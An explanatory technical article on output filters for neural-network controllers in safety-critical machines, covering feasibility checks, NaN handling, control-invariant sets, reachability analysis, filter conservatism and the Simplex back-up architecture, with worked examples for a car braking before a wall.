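# Output filters and fallbacks for infeasible model outputs in safety-critical control

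## What an output filter does between a model and a machine

An output filter checks each command a controller sends to a machine. It passes on commands the machine can safely carry out and replaces or blocks the rest. Engineers also call it a safety filter, a shield or a run time assurance system. The idea is older than modern machine learning, but it has become more pressing now that neural networks steer robots, drones and vehicles, because a large network is far harder to verify than a conventional controller.

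### The control loop

A machine under automatic control repeats one loop many times a second. Sensors measure the machine and its surroundings. Software turns the measurements into a state estimate, a best guess at things like position, speed and contact with other objects. A model uses that estimate, or the sensor data directly, to compute a command called the raw output. Actuators, such as motors, valves or brakes, then carry out a command, called the executed command, and the sensors measure the result. Without a filter, the executed command is the same as the raw output.

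The control loop often runs faster than the model. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of π0, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It computes 50 commands in one batch. A robot running at 20 commands a second carries out 16 of them before the model makes a new observation, and a robot running at 50 a second carries out 25, so the commands don't reflect anything that changes during those 0.8 or 0.5 seconds. Computing time adds to the delay. If the model needs 100 milliseconds and commands go out every 20, the first command is based on an observation 100 milliseconds old, the next on one 120 milliseconds old, and so on. A filter is therefore useful even behind a very good model, because a command can be safe when the model computes it and unsafe when it arrives, for example if a hand has entered the workspace in the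 meantime. Gao and colleagues describe a fast protective layer that checks the output of a slower model and withholds any batch that has passed its expiry time.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, define the filter as a function that takes the machine's state and the controller's command and outputs the command sent to the machine. It needs the state because thrust that is harmless in the middle of a room can be disastrous a metre from the wall. The filter must first keep the machine within its safety limits and, subject to that, stay as close as possible to the original command. An intervention is any step at which the filter changes the controller's raw output.

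This definition applies whatever produces the raw output, even if it is a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A collision-avoidance system, installed less than two years earlier, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. Hobbs and colleagues count that system as a filter of this kind, with the pilot in place of the model.

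The main practical attraction of an output filter is that it does not depend on the controller's design, so engineers can verify it once rather than each time someone retrains or enlarges the model. But the filter still shares inputs and hardware with the model, and Gao and colleagues point out that a stale state estimate, or a fault in shared memory or power, can disable both at once. Hobbs and colleagues themselves warn against treating a filter as a substitute for some confidence in the controller.

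### Why training does not keep a network inside the limits

Even a well-trained model may need a filter, because nothing in a typical network's last layer bounds its output. That layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by learned weights and adds them up. A network with one output for steering and one for braking can in principle emit any pair of real numbers, while the feasible set (the commands allowed in the machine's present state) contains only a small portion of those pairs.

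Training moves a model's outputs toward good answers on the training examples, but it does not guarantee that they stay within the limits. Min and Azizan (2024) note in *HardNet* that networks trained only on examples that respect the limits still often break them slightly on familiar kinds of input, and that nothing keeps the networks within the limits on unfamiliar ones. The danger is greatest where the right answer lies close to a limit, because a small approximation error is enough to cross it. Efficient control often means running close to a limit.

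A squashing function such as the hyperbolic tangent, applied to the last layer, can enforce the simplest limits by forcing each output into a fixed range, such as −1 to 1. This works for a motor that accepts only a certain range of voltages, but not for a rule like "the faster the car is going, the less it may steer", where the limit on one quantity depends on another. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) makes the same point about squashing functions in general, saying that they can express little more than a box, meaning a fixed range for each output.

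For anything more complicated, most practitioners add a penalty to training. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) describes this as the default method in deep learning. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs lie from the data. The penalty method minimises

L(θ) = L_data(θ) + ρ · L_penalty(θ)

instead, where θ stands for the network's weights, L_penalty grows as outputs stray outside the limits, and ρ sets how heavily the straying counts.

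Suppose a model outputs one coordinate y for a drone, the wall is at 6 metres, and some bad training examples pull the output toward 7. With a squared error and a squared penalty of weight ρ, training minimises (y − 7)² + ρ(y − 6)² for any y beyond the wall. The minimum is at y = 6 + 1/(1 + ρ), so the drone's target is 6.1 metres with ρ = 9 and 6.01 with ρ = 99. No finite ρ brings the target back to 6. A linear penalty, ρ(y − 6), puts y at exactly 6 once ρ reaches 2. This matches the general result that *Neural Slack Variables* reports, though deep learning practice mostly ignores such considerations.

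Even a penalty of the better shape acts only at the points where training evaluates it. In one experiment, *Neural Slack Variables* fitted a network to noisy data and required the curve to be monotone, meaning that it never switches between rising and falling. It checked this requirement on a fixed grid of points. The penalty fell to zero, but the curve still changed direction between the grid points, and this violation did not show up in the training loss.

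*PL-KKT-hPINN* (2026) compared how much three networks violated their limits: a plain network, a network trained with a penalty, and a network with a built-in correction step. The penalty network used whichever of 30 penalty-weight settings gave the smallest violations. Its violations were still only modestly smaller than the plain network's, and orders of magnitude larger than those of the network with the correction step. The toy case would lead one to expect a difference in this direction, but its size may not carry over to machines, because the limits in this test were equations, which an output must satisfy exactly, and staying inside a region is easier.

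The problem also arises in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A common formulation maximises the expected reward subject to a limit on expected harm, E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d, where cₜ measures the harm from unsafe events at step t and d is the limit for a whole run. This constrains only the average harm across runs, so if a collision counts as 1 and d is 0.1, a robot that has one collision in every ten runs on average satisfies the constraint.

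*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts safety claims into three levels. At the lowest level, the method only encourages the system to respect the limits. At the middle level, the system respects them with a stated probability, and at the top level it respects them at every step. Penalties and average budgets belong to the lowest level, however well they work in practice. Even a low error rate can produce frequent errors in a fast control loop. At 50 commands a second, a model that errs once in a million commands errs about every five and a half hours.

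Penalties are still useful. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) notes that penalty methods don't need the explicit model of the machine's behavior that a hard guarantee requires, and recommends them where unsafe actions do little damage. A penalty can't replace a filter, but it can reduce how often the filter has to intervene.

### Maruyama's two rules

*Guaranteeing Deep Neural Network Outputs in a Feasible Region*, by the computer scientist Hiroshi Maruyama (2018), illustrates the problem with a very simple example. A neural network has to give a drone in a room a target point to fly to, and the point has to be inside the room. Maruyama wrote the three-page paper for a December 2018 workshop in Nara, Japan, whose papers appeared online in *Evidence-based Security and Privacy and Machine Learning Systems Engineering* (CEUR Workshop Proceedings,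 2021).

Write x for the network's input, f(x) for its raw output and F for the feasible set, which here is the set of points in the room. A filter g can then follow one of two rules. The discarding rule is

g(x) = f(x) if f(x) is in F, and otherwise no output.

The snapping rule, which engineers also call projection, is

g(x) = f(x) if f(x) is in F, and otherwise the point z in F that makes the distance ‖z − f(x)‖ smallest.

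Put some numbers in. Let the room be 6 metres long, 4 wide and 3 high, and let the network output the point (7.5, 2, 1.5), which is a metre and a half beyond the end wall. The discarding rule yields nothing. The snapping rule yields (6, 2, 1.5), the nearest point of the room. (That point is on the wall itself, and a drone has a body, so in practice F had better be somewhat smaller than the room.)

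Both rules guarantee that no infeasible target gets through. But a drone in mid-air will do something in the next fiftieth of a second even if it receives no command. The discarding rule therefore needs a back-up, such as a default position or a human operator, to supply the missing command.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) requires that the back-up can bring the machine from any nearby state into a known safe region within a fixed time, without breaking a limit on the way, and then keep it there. A hover point in the middle of the room meets this standard only if the drone can reach it from wherever it is. Stopping can also be unsafe. Gao and colleagues give the example of a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride and falls over.

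The snapping rule has the advantage of always giving the drone a target, but it chooses the nearest allowed point based only on distance from the network's output. When the network outputs a point beyond the wall, its estimate of the wall's position may be slightly off, or its estimate of the whole room may be wrong. In the second case, there is no particular reason to prefer the nearest allowed point to any other allowed point.

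Later designs mostly elaborate on these two rules. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes the typical safety filter as a monitor that computes a safety margin, a fallback that can supply a safe command, and a rule that intervenes when the margin drops too low. Maruyama's test of whether a point is in F is the simplest such monitor. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses both rules in sequence. It passes a safe command unchanged, searches for the closest safe alternative to an unsafe one, and switches to a fallback controller if it finds none within a fixed number of search steps. Unlike Maruyama's test, this filter uses a learned function to estimate what is safe, so its guarantee is no better than that estimate.

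### Four responses to an infeasible output

Maruyama's paper also proposes a transformation that builds the limits into the network's last layer, so that the network cannot produce an infeasible output. With the two rules and the human operator, that makes four possible responses.

| Response | What the actuators receive | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Discard and replace | A command from a back-up controller | A back-up that is safe from the machine's present state, and a switch early enough for it to succeed |
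| Snap | The feasible command nearest to the raw output | A feasible set in mathematical form, a sensible measure of distance, and a computation that finishes within the control step |
| Build the limits into the model | The model's own output, feasible by construction | Limits that the last layer can compute for every input, with at least one feasible command each time |
| Ask a person | A command from a human operator | Enough time and information for the person to act, and a safe way for the machine to wait |

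Krasowski and colleagues classify the methods differently, as replacement, projection or masking, where masking means that the model can choose only among safe actions in the first place. They treat a human's command as one possible source of a replacement. This is reasonable in that the filter works the same way whoever supplies the command, but the timing is very different because a person can't respond within one control step, as a back-up controller can.

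A filter that works perfectly can still leave engineers worse informed. Suppose the drone's network outputs a target 6.1 metres down the 6-metre room on Monday, and one 600 metres away on Tuesday. The first is a small inaccuracy, but the second suggests a broken sensor or a confusion of units. The snapping rule changes both to 6 metres, so an engineer who has only a record of the executed commands sees two identical, unremarkable flights to the end of the room. Maruyama objected to filtering on similar grounds.

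*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if engineers train a model without a filter and add one only when the machine goes into service, the model may never learn to avoid unsafe commands itself. Filtering during training makes exploration safer, but the model may come to rely on the filter. Filtering can also introduce errors into the training data. The machine's behaviour follows from the executed command, so when the filter changes the model's output, a record that pairs the outcome with the raw output attributes the outcome to the wrong command.

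A filter built only to stop unsafe commands can destroy the evidence needed to find out why the model proposed them. The choice among the four responses depends on whether a filter can stop every unsafe command and still preserve that evidence.

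## Deciding which commands are feasible

A filter must detect an infeasible output before it can respond to it. For Maruyama's drone, the filter only had to test whether the target point lay inside the room. A real machine needs several tests, and their order matters because each relies on the ones before it.

### Five checks in order

1. Did the output arrive in time? A late output answers an old observation, so its value no longer matters.
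2. Is it a finite number? Computers hold most physical quantities as floating-point numbers, a format that also includes infinity and a special value called NaN ("not a number"), which results from impossible sums such as zero divided by zero.
3. Is it within fixed limits, such as an acceleration between −5 and +3 m/s²?
4. Is its rate of change allowed? The right comparison is with the last executed command, because the machine may never have carried out the last raw output.
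5. Is it safe in the machine's present state?

The first four checks take a few arithmetic operations each. The fifth accounts for nearly all the difficulty because it needs a model of how the machine moves. When an output fails a check, the filter skips the remaining checks and applies its response. Even a snapping filter needs a back-up command for a missing output or a NaN, because neither has a nearest feasible command.

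Programmers sometimes leave out the second check in the belief that the third covers it. Here is a natural way to clip an acceleration a to its limits:

```
if a < -5:  a = -5
if a > 3:   a = 3
send a
```

This code sends a NaN straight to the actuators. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute warns in its Java coding rules that every ordered comparison with NaN is false, so a NaN is neither below −5 nor above 3, and neither line changes it. The clamp function in the C++ standard library has the same gap. *Algorithms library*, a chapter of the draft C++ standard, defines its result as the lower bound if the value is below it, the upper bound if the value is above it, and otherwise the value itself. A note adds that floating-point numbers are fine if the programmer avoids NaN. Another common version, max(−5, min(3, a)), is arguably worse because in Python it turns a NaN into 3, which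 is full acceleration.

The code should test whether a command is acceptable, sending a only if a ≥ −5 and a ≤ 3. Both comparisons are false for NaN, so the code rejects it. A separate test for finiteness is still useful, because clipping would turn an output of +∞ into +3, which looks like an ordinary command.

In October 2020, a driverless race car hit a concrete wall after its steering signal became NaN, a value the team's checks did not cover. Stumpf (2020), in *Here's Why That Autonomous Race Car Crashed Straight Into a Wall*, relays the account of one of the team's engineers. Something turned the signal into NaN during a preparatory lap with a human at the wheel. When the car was then allowed to drive itself, it accelerated normally with its steering locked fully to the right. The team had written checks only for valid numbers. The NaN appeared on the monitors among some 1,500 other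 values, but the operators were watching a set of failure indicators that all stayed green.

### Why a range check is not enough

An output can pass the first four checks and still make a crash certain. Suppose a car can accelerate at anything from −5 to +3 m/s², receives a new command every 0.1 seconds, and is 12 metres from a wall at 10 m/s. If d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and a the command, then one step later

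d′ = d − 0.1v − 0.005a and v′ = v + 0.1a.

Under full braking the car needs v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres to stop. Two steps at +3 give the following.

| | Distance to wall (m) | Speed (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| After one step at +3 | 10.985 | 10.3 | 10.609 |
| After two steps at +3 | 9.94 | 10.6 | 11.24 |

Both commands were in range. After the first step the car can still stop with 38 centimetres to spare, but after the second it will hit the wall at 3.6 m/s even with the brakes fully on.

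To find the commands that would have been safe at the second step, require that the car can still stop afterwards:

(10.3 + 0.1a)²/10 ≤ 9.955 − 0.005a.

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives 0.01a² + 2.11a + 6.54 ≤ 0. Within the car's range, this holds for a from −5 to about −3.15, which is the feasible set. Coasting is infeasible, and so is braking at 3 m/s², which would leave 9.97 metres when the car needs 10. One step earlier, the same calculation allows the entire range from −5 to +3. The feasible set has shrunk to less than a quarter of its size in a tenth of a second, a change that a check with fixed limits can't detect.

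### Control-invariant sets

The calculation worked because it tested whether the command would leave the car in the set of states with d ≥ v²/10. From any state in this set, at least one allowed command (full braking, if necessary) keeps the car in the set. Control engineers call such a set control-invariant. The larger set of all states in which the car has not yet hit the wall is not control-invariant. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall but can't avoid it. They call the largest control-invariant set within the limits the viability kernel. Kalisiak and van de Panne, in *Approximate Safety Enforcement Using Computed Viability Envelopes*, describe its boundary as made up of "points of no return".

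For the car, the whole fifth check fits on one line. Write m = d − v²/10 for the margin, the distance the car would have left over if it braked fully from now on. One step at command a changes the margin to

m′ = m − 0.001(a + 5)(20v + a).

At a = −5 the loss is zero, so full braking preserves the car's margin. Any other command reduces it, and a command is feasible exactly when its loss is no greater than the current margin.

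Under the general condition given by Krasowski and colleagues, a command is safe only if every state it could lead to is within the limits and still offers at least one safe command. The definition is recursive so that safety carries over from each step to the next. A machine that starts with a safe command available, and executes only safe commands, always has another one. Without the second requirement, a filter could accept a series of commands that each keep the machine within the limits but eventually leave no safe command to substitute.

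A filter that tests only the next state also tends to intervene late and abruptly. In the car example, it allowed any command at one step and required strong braking at the next. Kalisiak and van de Panne, whose filter corrected a person's steering, found such corrections too severe. They had the filter predict several steps ahead so that it could correct earlier and with gentler turns.

The invariant set must also reflect the rate limit from the fourth check. Suppose the car's command may change by at most 2 m/s² per step. After one step at +3, the lowest commands available over the next four steps are +1, −1, −3 and then −5. By the time the car can brake at −5, it is 7.9 metres from the wall, travelling at 10 m/s, and needs 10 metres to stop, so the first step at +3 made the crash unavoidable. A correct set for this car must include the last executed command as a state variable, alongside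 distance and speed. Each such refinement increases the computation needed to find the set.

### Computing the set

A formula like d ≥ v²/10 is the best case because it is exact and takes almost no computation to check, but few machines are simple enough to have one.

The most general alternative is reachability analysis, which works backwards from failure to find every state that leads there whatever the controller does. In its Hamilton–Jacobi form, software covers the possible states with a grid and gives each grid point a number, initially its distance from the nearest failure. It then steps backwards in time, lowering a point's number whenever even the best command, against the worst disturbance, leads to a state with a lower one. The car's grid point at half a metre and 10 m/s starts at 0.5 and drops below zero almost at once, because no command prevents a collision within the next tenth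 of a second. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) describes each final number as the worst margin the machine will meet under the best possible control. The points whose numbers are not below zero form the safe set.

This method gives nearly the largest possible safe set, according to the review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, calculates that a grid with 101 values per variable needs 10,201 points for two variables, over 100 million for four, and over a trillion for six. A drone has twelve variables for its position, velocity, tilt and rotation, so its grid would need more than 10²⁴ points.

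Faster hardware has sped up the computation for problems with few variables. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solved a standard three-variable pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds on one workstation graphics card, with 51 grid points per variable. That is fast enough to recompute the set at every control step, so the set can follow changes in the wind or the road surface. Earlier work typically spent minutes to hours computing a set and then kept it fixed. A four-variable problem took 16 milliseconds with 31 points per variable, but 220 milliseconds with 51, nearly seven times what a loop running at 30 steps a second allows. Weekly and Bayen acknowledge that the exponential growth remains and that they "only move the constants". Jang and Xiao put the practical limit for grid methods at six variables.

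Some machines have structure that avoids much of this cost:

- If the equations of motion are linear, Fiacchini and Alamir (2017), in *Computing control invariant sets is easy*, could approximate the largest invariant set for 20 state variables and 10 inputs in under two seconds.
- In the car example, if a given speed is safe at some distance from the wall, every lower speed is safe there too, so it is enough to store one maximum speed per distance. Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems*, exploit an ordering of this kind. They computed sets on three-variable grids of a billion cells in under 50 milliseconds.
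- Set propagation does away with the grid and tracks a simple geometric shape that encloses all the states the machine could reach. For many versions, as *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) points out, the cost grows only polynomially with the number of variables. The shape usually encloses some states the machine could never reach, which makes the result cautious.

A filter can also test one state at a time instead of computing the whole set. It simulates the raw output for one step and then the back-up controller for the next few seconds. If the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still, the filter passes the raw output. In the car example, full braking after one step at +3 stops the car 38 centimetres short of the wall, but after two steps the car hits the wall, so the test agrees with the formula. Each check needs only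 one simulated path, however many state variables there are, and Hobbs and colleagues recommend the approach for complex machines. They add that longer predictions are less reliable, and that a path checked only at sample points could break a limit between them. Predictive filters extend this idea, while barrier functions start from a formula for the set.

Simulating a back-up tests only that back-up, so it can reject a state from which another manoeuvre would be safe. Hobbs and colleagues consider a vehicle that moves at a constant speed and whose only escape manoeuvre is a left turn with a radius of 1 metre. If it is driving parallel to a wall on its left, the manoeuvre takes it towards the wall and round in a circle, so their formula requires it to be at least 2 metres from the wall. A right turn would be safe at any distance. The earlier car example avoided this problem only because full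 braking is the best response from every state.

For machines with many variables, researchers increasingly train a neural network to approximate the values that a grid would hold. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, report accurate results on test problems with up to 80 variables. However, a network's errors can fall on either side of the safety boundary. Jang and Xiao distinguish false-unsafe errors, which only reduce performance, from false-safe errors, which are the failures a filter exists to prevent. Their training method biases the network towards false-unsafe errors, and in their tests almost no run that began in a state the network marked safe ended in a collision. They do not call this a guarantee, because the theorem behind the method applies to the training objective and not to the trained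 network.

### Safe commands that a filter rejects

None of these methods can prove every safe command safe. Krasowski and colleagues define the provably safe commands as a subset of the safe ones, so a sound filter may reject a safe command but never accepts an unsafe one. A filter's conservatism is how often it rejects safe commands. Some of it comes from the shortcuts above, such as relying on a single back-up manoeuvre, and some from uncertainty about the machine.

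A small allowance for uncertainty can make a filter reject many safe commands. At its starting point, the car is 12 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s. If the brakes deliver 5 m/s², every command in the range is safe. An engineer worried about a wet road might design the filter for 4.5 m/s² instead. The filter then rejects every command above about −0.49 m/s², which is 44% of the range, and all of those commands are safe if the road is dry. Overestimating the brakes is worse. If the filter is designed for 5 m/s² but the wet road allows only 4.5 m/s², it accepts a command of +3 m/s², after which the car needs 11.79 metres to stop and has only 10.985.

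*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a basic dilemma for any guarantee that rests on a model. The framework estimates the model's error from flight data as the machine operates. The safe set grows where the model proves accurate, and the filter intervenes early where observations contradict it. Under this filter, a small drone learned to fly up and down near the ground without crashing, and it backed away when the researchers turned on a fan that the model did not include.

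Measuring conservatism requires knowing which rejected commands were safe, and that is usually possible only in simulation. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, November 2026) reports such measurements for filters that have no explicit state. A world model is a network that compresses camera images and other sensor data into a short list of numbers, called a latent, and predicts how the list will change. A filter that reads only the latent can't distinguish two situations that the compression has made identical. If one is safe and the other isn't, the filter must either accept a hazard or reject a safe command.

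Mootz and colleagues compared three filter designs in a simulation where a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze. A block sat at a random place in the maze, visible only to the camera. Each command was a series of five pushes, and counted as hazardous if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that followed. The data came from 3,000 runs of random commands. In the first design, the filter read the latent of an ordinary world model. In the second, the world model was also trained on labels marking commands as safe or hazardous. The third left the world model unchanged and gave the filter a separate encoder, a network that compressed the same sensor data but learned only from the safety labels.

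For a fair comparison, each filter was tuned to miss about 2% of hazards. A filter gives every command a danger score and rejects those at or above a threshold. Each filter's threshold was set at the 11th lowest score it gave to 598 known hazards, so about ten of them passed.

| What the filter reads | Overlap | Safe commands rejected | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
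| Latent of the ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Latent of a world model trained with safety labels too | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Latent of a separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

Their new measure, overlap, groups similar latents and commands into cells and counts the share of safe commands that fall in a cell with at least one hazard. They proved that a filter which makes one decision per cell must reject at least this share of safe commands to accept no hazard in the data. Overlap depends on how fine the cells are. With twice as many divisions of the latent, the separate encoder's overlap fell to 37%, so the measure is better for comparing designs than for predicting how often a deployed filter will reject safe commands. The trained filters could make distinctions within a cell, and they rejected far fewer safe commands than the overlap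 suggests.

The column on block hazards is the most worrying because it shows that a filter can meet its target on average and still miss many hazards of one kind. All three filters met the 2% target over all hazards, but the one on the ordinary world model accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused, because its latent representation had lost the block. Mootz and colleagues confirmed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same command was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model told none of the pairs apart, while the one with the separate encoder told 86% apart.

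The latent caused only part of the conservatism. The same type of classifier, given the exact positions of the ball and the block, still rejected 25.9% of safe commands, more than the filter with the separate encoder. Tightening the target for accepted hazards from 2% to 0.2% raised the share of safe commands rejected from 16.1% to 28.0% with the separate encoder, and from 30.2% to 66.8% with the ordinary latent.

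With no filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all runs ended in a collision. The separate encoder's filter kept the success rate at 72% and cut collisions to about 7%, while the other two filters stopped the ball short of most goals. All these runs used one maze and one world model. The 2% figure strictly applies only to random commands like those used in calibration, and a planner heading for a goal does not choose commands at random.

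## Discarding the output and switching to a back-up controller

The simplest response to an infeasible output is to discard it and switch to another controller. Maruyama's discarding rule does not specify where the replacement command comes from. Control engineers have worked on that question since the 1990s, mostly under the name "Simplex architecture".

### The Simplex architecture

A Simplex system has two controllers and a monitor. The high-performance controller normally runs the machine. It does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe, and today it is often a neural network. The back-up controller is simple enough for engineers to verify, though it may work slowly or do nothing except bring the machine to rest. The monitor is the output filter. At each control step it does the following:

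1. Predict the state the machine would reach if it executed the raw output.
2. Check whether the back-up could keep the machine safe from that state onwards.
3. If so, execute the raw output.
4. If not, discard it, execute the back-up's command and leave the back-up in control.
5. While the back-up is in control, test a separate condition for handing control back.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, trace the design to work in 1994 by the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues, who wanted to try out new controllers on dangerous machines without risking an accident. Its best-known statement is the article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, in which Sha (2001) questioned the common belief that diversity in software makes it robust. The article proposed a form of forward recovery, in which a system deals with a fault by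 moving on to a safe state. (A machine has little choice in this, because it can't undo a movement as a database undoes a transaction.)

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting example. A programmer has a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that is verified. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or change items, then checks in a single pass that the list is in order. If the result is wrong or late, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is correct no matter what replaces the fast program, even a person sorting by hand.

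Steering a machine is harder, because often nobody can check whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to check only where the command would take the machine. The monitor rejects any command that might lead to a state from which the back-up controller can't recover, and gives the others "the benefit of doubt". The high-performance controller can therefore be clumsy, wasteful or wrong, as long as the back-up can still rescue the machine. This guarantees safety, but not that the machine will complete its task.

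Sha uses the Boeing 777 as an example from practice. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Sha counts these laws as simple because so little about them remains unchecked, although they are hardly simple in the everyday sense. While flying the aircraft, the normal controller should keep it within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

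The argument holds only if faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the back-up or the monitor, and both get their computing time on schedule. Neural networks make this difficult because they usually run on large software libraries under a general-purpose operating system. Nesti and colleagues isolate the network from the monitor and back-up with a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The network runs in one virtual machine, while the monitor and back-up run in another, which alone has access to the motors.

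Their monitor also checks that the network has delivered a fresh command. In one of their test machines, a new command was due every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured round trips to the network took 3.976 milliseconds, leaving 24 microseconds to spare. Other round trips could take longer, so the freshness check is worth having.

### Switching while the back-up can still succeed

In the braking example, the car can accelerate at 3 m/s² for one step and still stop 38 centimetres short of the wall, but after two such steps it can no longer stop in time. A back-up controller that always commands −5 m/s² must therefore take over before the second step, while the car is still 11 metres from the wall and nothing looks wrong yet.

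A monitor that checks only the present state would pass the second +3, because the car can still stop at that point. The monitor can compensate with a buffer, switching whenever the margin is smaller than the most that any single command could use up. At 10.3 m/s that is 0.001 × 8 × (20 × 10.3 + 3), or 1.67 metres. But the buffer doesn't take the model's command into account, so the monitor can discard safe outputs. If the model had output −4 at the second step, the command would have been safe and used only 20 centimetres of margin, but the buffered monitor would still have discarded it.

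Nesti and colleagues used a present-state monitor on a rotary pendulum, a standard test for fast controllers. A motor swings a horizontal arm to keep a pole, which turns freely at the end of the arm, balanced upright. The high-performance controller was a small neural network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation. The back-up was a linear controller, which sets the motor voltage to a weighted sum of the errors in the arm and pole angles and their speeds.

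The monitor has to know the back-up's region of attraction, the set of states from which the back-up will bring the pole upright again. No formula gives this region exactly. The researchers therefore fitted an ellipsoid inside it,

xᵀPx < 1,

where x lists the four errors and P is a matrix chosen to make the ellipsoid as large as possible. The left-hand side is a single number that is 0 when the pole is upright and still, and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. Computing it took less than half a microsecond. When it reaches 1, the back-up takes over.

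Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee would require predicting the next state, since one bad command could carry the pole from inside the ellipsoid to beyond recovery. They left the prediction out because time was limited and the ellipsoid lies well within the true recoverable region. To check that the ellipsoid was conservative enough, they sampled states on its boundary in simulation while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the back-up recovered from all of them. On the real pendulum, they gave the pole a push that the network could not handle. The monitor switched to the back-up, which steadied the pole, and the network then resumed control. They report this as an illustrative run and give no failure rate, so it is evidence that the mechanism works but does not show how reliably.

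The F-16's ground collision avoidance system deliberately switches late. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would turn off a system that pulled up whenever the ground was near. The designers' first priority was to do no harm, followed by not impeding the pilot and then avoiding the ground. The system therefore waits until it is almost too late for its only manoeuvre, which is to roll the wings level and pull up at about 5 g.

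A rough calculation shows how much that moment varies. Gravity cancels about 1 g of the pull, which leaves about 4 g to bend the flight path upwards. If the path is a circular arc, an aircraft at speed v in a dive of angle γ loses a height of

v²(1 − cos γ)/(4g)

before it is level. At 300 m/s this comes to about 310 metres in a 30-degree dive and 1,150 metres in a 60-degree dive. Every second spent rolling the wings level beforehand costs another 150 or 260 metres. A fixed minimum altitude would be far too cautious for a shallow dive or far too late for a steep one, much as a fixed limit on acceleration failed to protect the car.

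### What the back-up can do

The simplest back-up repeats the last executed command. This is a reasonable way to cover one or two lost messages on a machine whose situation changes slowly. But the filter approved that command for an earlier state, and it may no longer be safe. The car's +3 command, for example, was safe at one step and fatal at the next. Engineers who use this method should work out how long each command stays safe. The car starts with 2 metres of margin and loses exactly 1 metre per step when coasting at 10 m/s, so it can coast for two steps before it must brake.

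Another option is a fixed default, usually zero, but zero is often not neutral. It lets the car coast towards the wall, and it gives the pendulum no voltage, so the pole falls. The effect of zero also depends on what the command controls. A robot arm holding a weight stays still if it receives a velocity command of zero, but drops the weight if it receives a torque command of zero.

Stopping is the natural fallback for ground vehicles, though an aircraft in flight can't use it. It requires enough room to brake and a safe place to stand still, which rules out a railway crossing.

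A stored escape plan is more flexible. At each step, before accepting the raw output, the monitor looks for a sequence of commands that would bring the machine to safety afterwards, and checks it. If it finds none in time, the machine carries out the plan stored at the previous step. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) shows that run-time checks of this kind can replace advance verification of the back-up. The back-up can then be a neural network, because the monitor checks each plan it produces. However, a stored plan can become unsafe if another vehicle moves into its path. Because its commands are fixed, it may also fail in a gust of wind or on a patch of ice that the check didn't allow for.

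A simpler controller, like the one on the pendulum, responds to disturbances and may continue the task. It fails if it takes over outside its region of attraction or receives a wrong state estimate. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a laboratory testbed in which model cars sometimes collided. Crenshaw used Simplex to improve the camera system that located the cars. The improved system reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time. It also reported its confidence, so that other software could stop a car whose position was uncertain.

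Designers can combine these options. Nesti and colleagues' second test machine was a rover that drove itself along a corridor using a lidar (a laser sensor) that measured the distance ahead and at 45 degrees to each side. As the rover approached an obstacle, the safe controller first capped its speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and finally stopped it until a person gave permission to continue. When the researchers commanded the rover to drive straight at a wall at nearly 3 m/s, it stopped short. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the rover triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond control step.

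They also simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands, which its last layer normally limits to 1 m/s. The rover still completed the 20-metre course without a safety stop. It weaved along the straight, and the speed caps took effect both there and in the bends.

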